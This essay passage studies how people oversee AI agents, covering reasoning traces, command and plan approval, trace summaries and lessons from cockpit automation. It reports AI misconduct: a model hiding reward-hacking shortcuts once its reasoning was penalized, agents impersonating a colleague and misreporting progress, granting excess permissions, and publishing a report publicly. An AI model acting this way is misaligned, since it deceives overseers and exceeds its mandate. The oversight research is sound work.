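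Real labeling projects have run into milder versions of this problem. When Lightman and colleagues began collecting labels, people rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Solutions often got stuck in what the researchers call "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress. They then switched to showing labelers complete solutions. In one of Fan and colleagues' four sets of tasks, labelers judged 64.3% of the steps in failed runs correct. An overseer who saw a random step from one of those runs would probably approve it.

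### Whether readers know which steps mattered

Overseers also read reasoning to find out why a model did something. To do this, they need to know which earlier steps affected the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They used reasoning about simple math problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. For each of 50 questions, they chose a target sentence and found one earlier sentence whose removal made the model write something different in place of the target. Readers had to pick that earlier sentence out of four, and were even shown how the replacement would begin.

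The 80 participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, but the popular answer was right only about 40% of the time, so a second reader would often repeat the first one's mistake.

One example suggests why people do so badly. The problem is about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option of the four is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though another repeats the 60-meter figure from the problem and looks like the obvious answer. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model starts on something else, but it can do without the repeated figure because the figure is still in the problem.

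So readers may have been right about which sentence justifies the target, but wrong about which one caused it. A labeler who only has to decide whether a line is correct doesn't need to know the cause. The cause matters more to an investigator who reads a trace after an incident and concludes that the agent deleted a file because of something it wrote ten lines earlier.

Readers' scores depended more on which model wrote the reasoning than on anything about the readers. They averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, the latter below chance. Levy and colleagues tested only these two models, using easy problems and single sentences, and acknowledge that people might do better with units larger or smaller than a sentence.

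### Punishing the description

In a math solution, the written steps are the work itself, so improving a step improves the solution. An agent's reasoning instead describes an action that happens somewhere else, such as in a file or on a website, so training can change the description without changing the action.

Google saw this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning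 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning and 1,260 at the end, an increase of 26%. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the penalty had this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 extra points and the penalty is 10 points. In the first column of results, the penalty applies when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. In the second, it applies when a separate check of the code finds one, which happens half the time.

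| What the model does | Penalty based on the reasoning | Penalty based on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | −7 | −2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | +3 | −2 |

With the first penalty, taking the shortcut silently earns the most reward, so training will favor it even if the model never plans to hide anything. With the second, doing the task properly earns the most reward, and staying silent about a shortcut makes no difference.

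Google also did a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the model's thoughts. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% increase in shortcuts, which the model might have learned anyway. The run was also small and didn't contribute to any released model.

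Penalties from human raters would create the same incentive. A rater who marks down the line "I could just hard-code the expected answers" may mean to discourage cheating, but also penalizes the model for admitting it. Marking down a bad line in a math solution is harmless because deleting the line removes the error. The rater of an agent's reasoning would instead need to judge what the agent then did to the code, and keep the reasoning as evidence.

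Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), which covers research by Google DeepMind's alignment team, takes a slightly more flexible view. The team developed a framework for deciding when developers can train on written reasoning without making it much harder to understand.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra model, Astra can do more than its predecessor without writing any reasoning, and has more control over the reasoning it does write. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". It may then be most useful to judge the steps an agent takes outside its reasoning,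 such as the commands it asks permission to run.

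## Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission at two levels. Before a large job, it can present a plan, such as "move the login code into its own module, update the pages that use it, then run the tests". During the job, it can show a permission prompt for each command. The plan is the higher-level description under the by-test, because the agent carries out the plan by running the commands.

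Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Much of the gap could come from differences other than how hard people think about each. Users often reject a plan to ask for a change, even if they like most of it, whereas few people want to revise a command that runs the tests. Plans are also rarer, while users can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Finally, a user who rejects a bad plan never sees the bad commands that would have followed, so careful review of plans should lower the rejection rate for commands.

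A 97% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless either. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. Bad commands are probably uncommon too, although many irreversible actions are fine, such as sending an email the user asked for, and some reversible ones are mistakes. A test of whether people read what they approve has to include commands they ought to refuse.

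### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. Auto mode, the automated reviewer that judges an agent's actions without reading its prose, blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

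| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from a person as well as auto mode's automated reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of the ones it missed.

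The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted. Some may have reasonably assumed that the test environment was disposable. A programmer might read a command more carefully if it would delete a week of her own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than someone working alone.

A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer can stop every dangerous command by refusing everything. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own employees. The comparison is incomplete because there is no matching figure for the testers, but they seem unlikely to have done better than auto mode overall, given how few dangerous commands they refused.

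Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm.

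The company that makes the product published these figures in a post explaining why it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team users. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is reasonable only if those people review more carefully than the testers did.

### Why people let it through

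Repetition is the most obvious explanation. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

Repetition within a session also can't be the main reason for the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their ordinary work.

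Another possible cause is that dangerous commands are rare. Someone who has approved a long series of harmless commands has good evidence that the next one is harmless too, and reading it takes time. This cause is hard to separate from repetition, because each harmless prompt adds to the tedium and also strengthens the evidence.

The level of description could also matter. A user reading a command has to work out what it will do, whereas a plan usually states a purpose that the user can compare with what they wanted. Anthropic's figures can't isolate this cause, because the testers never saw the same dangerous act as part of a plan. Research on airline pilots comes closer to isolating it.

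### Pilots and management by consent

Under management by consent, an automated system proposes an action and can't carry it out until a person agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a problem that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

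*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of problem that occurred. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, for example because it tells the pilot to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way. This distinction is close to the one between a bad plan and a bad command that serves a good plan.

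Pilots often missed both kinds of conflict, especially under time pressure. They did worse on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. The pilots were trained professionals and every scenario contained a problem, so a lack of expertise or a long run of harmless requests doesn't explain the result well. The result suggests that people find it harder to judge how a machine will do something than whether it should do it.

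The two kinds of conflict differ in more than level, though. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, adds that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check only the instruments that would confirm what they expect. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach. Pilots often don't look for the deletion because they don't expect it. A programmer who approves a database update might likewise check that the new column has appeared and miss that an old one is now empty.

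A higher-level description doesn't guarantee that people will catch a bad goal. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded the controllers' instructions into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. They knew less about the aircraft's current state, and the instruction looked normal to a pilot who didn't have the current altitude in mind. Someone who approves an agent's plan without knowing the state of the project could make the same mistake.

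### Separating the causes

An experiment could separate the effects of level of description, repetition and rarity by having programmers judge the same harmful act under different conditions. The programmers would spend several days working on their own projects, so that they had something to lose. Eventually the agent would propose emptying a database that held their work.

The researchers would randomly vary three things. Some participants would see only the command, while others would see a step in a plan: "Empty the project database so that the tests start clean." The request would come after either 5 or 60 earlier requests, of which either none or one in five would have been harmful.

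| Cause | What the results should show |
|---|---|
| Level of description | More people refuse the plan step than the command, even after 5 requests |
| Repetition | Fewer people refuse after 60 requests than after 5, even if harmful requests are common |
| Low rate of danger | More people refuse if harmful requests are common, after the same number of requests |

More than one of these could be true. The plan step also names the effect, which a reader of the command has to infer, so a third description should show the command with a one-line note such as "This empties the project database." If people refuse that as often as the plan step, designers could fix permission prompts by adding the effect, without asking anyone to approve plans. The researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, since people who have recently seen several harmful ones may start refusing more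 requests of any kind.

Such a study is affordable, since it would need about 1,200 people, not many more than Anthropic hired. Three descriptions, two lengths and two rates of danger make twelve groups, and about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 17% from one of 5%.

### What a plan can't show

Approving plans alone would be risky even if the experiment favored plans. A person who approves only the plan can't catch a wrong argument, the part of a command that specifies what to act on. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, received permission to fly directly to a navigation point called Rozo. The plan was sound, but they entered "R" into the flight computer, which selected a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. As Olson recounts, the aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending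 among mountains and crashed.

Anthropic describes a similar mistake by its own agent. An employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role that gave full administrative control of the account. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to "Set up read-only billing access" in a plan, because the excessive permission was visible only in the command, where auto mode caught it.

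Plans can also become outdated when something fails. In another incident at the company, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Approving the internal upload didn't amount to approving public release, which the user had no reason to anticipate.

Agents can depart from a plan even when nothing has failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager would have approved the plan to ask Alex Turner for the location, but a prompt showing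 the name change would have given the manager a good chance to stop it.

Wang and colleagues had a language model identify where the failure began in 95 unsuccessful agent runs. It placed 24 in deliberation, where an agent chooses or revises a plan or action, and 34 in execution. It traced another 13 to the setting of the task's goals and limits, and the rest to later steps, such as an agent misreading a result. A reviewer who approved only the opening plan could therefore not have seen many of the errors.

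The study also gives some support for reviewing plans. Half the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and in 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if restored to an earlier state. However, most of these runs were failed attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions could differ for agents that damage files or leak data.

Approving commands one at a time can also fail, because a series of acceptable commands can add up to a bad result, as with the paired gambles. The two kinds of approval work better together if the reviewer judges each command against the plan. For the billing request, the reviewer would ask whether this role gives read-only access, which is a narrower question than whether the command looks safe.

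### What counts as one action

Programmers often join commands with the symbol &&, which runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded. An agent might join "go to the folder of temporary files" to "delete everything in the current folder". Taken separately, the first command is harmless, but an overseer can't judge the second, because it deletes the contents of whatever folder the agent is in.

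Anthropic therefore instructs auto mode to treat the whole chain as one action and to judge its effect, not its surface text. If an agent writes commands into a file and then runs it, the reviewer judges those commands. If a program assembles a command from fragments, the reviewer judges the assembled command. Otherwise, an agent could, even unintentionally, get a dangerous operation past the reviewer by wrapping it in something that looks routine.

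Treating a chain of commands as one action settles the level at which it is judged, but a reviewer may still miss the part that matters. If eleven routine commands surround one that deletes a backup, choosing "allow" approves all twelve. The approval prompt might therefore need to keep the chain together while pointing out its most harmful part.

Judging an action's effect can also require facts that aren't in the command. The Git command `git reset --hard` discards any changes the programmer hasn't yet saved to the project's history. It can destroy a day's work, but does no harm if everything has been saved. According to Anthropic, auto mode now sees the state of the project before it judges a command like this. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private, because the same command can be an ordinary backup or a leak.

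Pilots have run into the same problem. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, France, tried to set a descent angle of 3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. The crew could have checked the number they typed and still missed the mistake, because the number meant something different in that mode.

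Many users approve broad classes of commands in advance. An allow-rule lets an agent run certain commands without asking, and as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. The most common kind allows any command that begins with the name of a programming language, such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a rule that checks only the first word of the command allows almost any effect. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is running.

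Designers also choose which actions need no review. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without review because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. The user may not be able to undo the effects of running an edited file, so the reviewer checks the file's contents when the agent runs it.

### From approving to interrupting

Users can also stop an agent while it is working, without having approved each command beforehand. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

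In aviation, this is called management by exception, where the automation acts on its own and a person steps in if necessary. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it gave them control. But they shifted toward management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or considered the task less critical. Programmers who turn off prompts for routine work may be giving up control for the same reasons.

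Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is plausible, but users who approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. The change may also reflect which users stayed. The study covered accounts less than five months old, so a user needed roughly five sessions a day to reach 750, and people who use an agent that heavily probably differed from other users from the start.

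By Claude's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these reasons concern whether the work is going well, and an agent can make good progress on a task while doing something dangerous.

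Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong module and restore the old version, but a deletion can finish in a tenth of a second, before anyone can react. Rare irreversible commands therefore still need a check before they run.

The agent can also ask the user for a decision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping itself was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Offering a choice between approaches lets the user decide on the plan when the decision matters, but only if the agent recognizes that there is something to decide.

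### Permission that grows by small steps

A reviewer who judges requests one at a time might also accept a gradual change that they would reject if it came all at once. An agent might first ask to read a settings file, then to edit one line, then to edit the security settings, and finally to turn them off. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people are more likely to approve misconduct that develops gradually.

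In their first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of jars of pennies, each with somebody's estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but one time in ten the estimate was checked, and they lost $5 if it was too far off. The jars always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before they jumped to about $14. The other group saw the estimates climb by about 40 cents a round to the same level.

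Over the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. People who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for people who had seen them jump. Signing a false statement paid slightly better than refusing, since 4% of $14 is 56 cents, just above the expected penalty of 50 cents. Overseers of agents have a similar incentive to approve, because approval keeps the work moving.

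This finding now has little support. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origins of data in papers by Francesca Gino and her colleagues, that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman says he never had the raw data.

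Evidence is also mixed on whether people's own dishonesty grows gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments in which getting away with small violations made larger ones easier to justify. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports on four others that provide evidence against the idea. Neither set concerns people who approve someone else's actions, so the prediction that overseers will overlook an agent's gradual misconduct remains a guess.

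Permissions can widen step by step even if people notice every change. A user tired of approving the same test command clicks "don't ask again", then adds a rule allowing all Python programs, and later turns the prompts off. Anthropic found that the share of users with a handwritten allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Each choice can be sensible after a hundred harmless prompts, but together they remove the review the user started with.

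An automated reviewer avoids the fatigue that repeated prompts cause in people, but it can still apply a permission too broadly. In early tests of auto mode, Anthropic found that the reviewer sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

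## How much detail a reviewer needs to find an error

Users who stop approving each command have to check an agent's work afterward, usually from its trace, which can be much longer than the answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the names of two cities, leaving a trace of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, perhaps as long as looking up the answer.

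A reviewer needs something shorter than the full record of an AI's actions, but any shorter version leaves something out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what people miss. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

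### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and read the full trace. One job was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

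"It compared the price of annual passes with the price of daily tickets" is a true description of what the agent did. But the agent made the comparison partly by guessing a price. Under the by-test, "it guessed a price" is a lower-level description, and a reviewer needs it to find the error.

The other jobs went better. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes failed, as did one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. More detail from the same log wouldn't have helped, because the log was wrong.

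These numbers measure what a person and an agent achieved together, so they don't show how many errors a careful reader would have found. Participants were also doing several things at once and sometimes changed their minds about what they wanted. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good enough.

Many participants found the trace repetitive and looked into it only if the final answer seemed odd. Developers seem to do something similar at work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described relying on spot checks and rough judgment instead of full review. This approach can miss a total based on a guessed ticket price, because the total doesn't look odd.

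### Three kinds of summary

Grunde-McLaughlin's team next replaced the long trace with a summary, though participants could still open the original. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
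| Cited text | A written justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | Requirements for the answer, and assumptions the agent had made | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

For a question about the price of a Friday train, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Friday trains. For a question about museum membership, an assumption might be that the family wouldn't bring guests.

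The checklist beat the flowchart by only six judgments. The researchers tested each summary on a different set of tasks, and each set contained only two wrong answers, so one unusually obscure error in the flowchart set could explain much of the gap. People also spent longer with the checklist, and the extra time may have helped them regardless of what was on it.

Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the same. A flowchart encourages this inference because it shows little except the process. Others found it reassuring that the agent had supplied evidence, even when they hadn't looked at all of it.

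But people also struggled without the process. One complained that the checklist's "context is very torn apart", and another couldn't combine its separate items into a decision. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the final study, the researchers put the checklist and the full trace on the same screen. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it.

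Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which avoids the main problem with the comparison of summaries.

They reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

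g = correction for small samples × (new average − old average) / typical spread

For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the typical spread of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

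| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few people, all three intervals are wide. The data are compatible with no time saved, and the interval for the increase in false confidence only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence may still be too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgments by one person as if different people had made them.

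The published percentages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They were slightly more accurate with the new one because they accepted all the right answers, whereas they had rejected two with the ordinary trace. Of the answers they approved, 67% were right with the ordinary trace and 69% with the new display, compared with 50% if they had approved everything.

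The change in confidence could matter more. With the ordinary trace, people's average confidence was 5.1 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so a hesitant approval was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so hesitation would have done little to help a company decide which approvals needed a second opinion.

The green check marks may partly explain the result. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. Checklists from an independent source might work better, though a second AI would make its own mistakes. The comparison may also understate the benefit of a better display, because participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves.

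### What a reasonable process proves

These results are a problem for process-based oversight if reviewers judge the process at too high a level. "Look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare with the passes" is a good method, but an overseer who rewards the agent for following it will give the same reward whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. A flowchart of a web search only describes the work and, unlike the lines of a math solution, doesn't contain it.

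Judging only the answer has the opposite weakness. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps the agent had taken.

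A flowchart might not have revealed the shortcut either, since "calculated average speeds, then compared them" sounds right. In both cases, the reviewer needs the fact that shows whether the agent did the step properly or only appeared to. For the aquarium, that fact is where the youth price came from, and for the flies, it's how many flies went into the average. Listing things the agent looked for but couldn't find would also help. One participant ranked the checklist first because it was the only summary that listed them.

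### Helping with the plan

People might judge an agent's work better if they took part in it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone worked on six simulated tasks, three of which started with a flawed plan. The table shows how often the final result was correct for three of the tasks and on average.

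| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. It left out a transaction unless somebody split the step, and few people did. On the alarm task, the plan was already good, and people who edited it tended to make it worse. On the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who were checking its actions could correct this. This was the only task on which involving people in execution clearly improved the result.

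Taking part in planning didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. Of those who saw the flawed currency plan and couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the right outcome, which it never did. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". So although Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, we can't conclude that they reject the flawed ones.

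In other cases, the measure of trust used by He and colleagues is harsh because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The plan for paying off a credit card was imperfect, for example, but it led to the right result 78% of the time without any help.

Of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still produced a wrong result, and in nearly half of these the agent had used a wrong setting in some action. Today's agents would make far fewer such errors, but there is less reason to think that people have become more suspicious of a plan with neatly numbered steps.

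### Moving between levels

Several systems let reviewers start with an overview and open the details they want. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which arranges a coding agent's trace in layers, from the whole task down to single actions. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes another such interface. Eight people using it answered questions about an agent's work in an average of 90 seconds, compared with 145 for an existing tool. That test measured how quickly people could find information, and finding information is easier than noticing that it is wrong.

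Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, describe a system for agents that analyze data. It turns the log of each stage into five levels, which the user changes with a slider:

1. The title of the stage, such as "Feature Engineering".
2. A short summary of what the agent accomplished.
3. A list of the sub-steps.
4. The same list with files, commands and settings.
5. The original code and output.

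In one MUSE example, an agent prepares sales records for a forecast and deletes every row with a missing value. This removes the early history of each product in each store, some of which might have been useful. Nobody could tell this from the title, and most managers wouldn't notice it in the code. MUSE therefore also attaches warnings to suspicious steps and suggests repairs.

Chen and colleagues compared MUSE with raw logs and with an earlier system called DiLLS, which has three levels. Five people used each one, and each person did two tasks. They produced a sound analysis in 5 of 10 attempts with raw logs, and in 9 of 10 with both DiLLS and MUSE. The average time was 26 minutes with raw logs, 19 with DiLLS and 17 with MUSE, though the difference between DiLLS and MUSE could easily have been chance. The raw logs also came without warnings, so we can't tell how much of the improvement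 over them came from the levels.

People using MUSE trusted their results more than people using DiLLS did, although both groups succeeded equally often. This resembles the extra confidence in the aquarium researchers' last study, and it's a reason not to judge such systems by how users feel about them.

MUSE users did fix more of the problems the system pointed out, an average of 2.8 each compared with 0.8 for DiLLS users. But they mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix, such as testing a model on more than one sample of the data. They requested only two revisions in response to warnings about what the data meant, even though unchecked assumptions about the data were the agents' most common mistake. A slider can show reviewers that the agent treated a column as monthly revenue, but they need to know the data to tell whether that is correct.

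### Showing purpose and mechanism together

Engineers who designed control rooms for power plants faced this problem decades earlier. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied how technicians and operators diagnose faults, and noticed that they switch between thinking about what equipment is for and how it works. He proposed describing a system at five levels, called the abstraction hierarchy. Each level is the reason for the level below it and the means of achieving the level above it, so the order is much like the one the by-test gives. The last column below is an invented example of how the levels could apply to an agent.

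| Level | Hot-water plant | Agent moving customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply enough water at the right temperature | Let every customer use the new system |
| Abstract function | Water and energy going in must come out or accumulate | Every old record must be in the new database or on a list of rejects |
| Generalized function | Pumping, heating, storing | Exporting, converting, importing |
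| Physical function | The state of each pump, valve and heater | Each command and its settings |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | Which files and servers are involved |

Around 1990, Rasmussen and Kim Vicente turned this into a method called ecological interface design. An ecological display shows the state of the pumps and valves, as a conventional one does, but also the system's purpose and, most usefully, the relationships that should hold at the levels in between. If a tank leaks, the operator can see that the water going in no longer matches the water coming out, even if nobody thought to install a leak alarm.

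Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on a simulated plant with two reservoirs. In one experiment, two small groups practiced for about six months. One group's display showed only the equipment, while the other's also showed the flows of water and energy. Their average times on ordinary trials were similar, but people who saw only the equipment were less consistent and occasionally took far longer. The group with the fuller display was also better at diagnosing faults. But the fuller display helped only people who thought about what they saw. Those who just reacted to the shapes on the screen gained a shallow understanding of the plant and did no better than people who saw only the equipment.

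Later work on a simulated pasteurizer suggested that such displays can lose their advantage in diagnosis when a plant has too few sensors, because they calculate the relationships from sensor readings. The false check marks in the web-agent study had a similar cause, a faulty record.

None of these experiments involved AI agents, and an agent's task may have nothing as dependable as the conservation of energy. For example, no equation can determine whether a hotel is charming. But many tasks do have relationships that a display could show. If 10,000 records leave the old database, 9,940 arrive in the new one and the list of rejects is empty, a reviewer can see that something is wrong without reading any commands. MUSE's five levels instead show the same work in more or less detail, and a reviewer could read all of them without comparing the number of records that left with the number that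 arrived.

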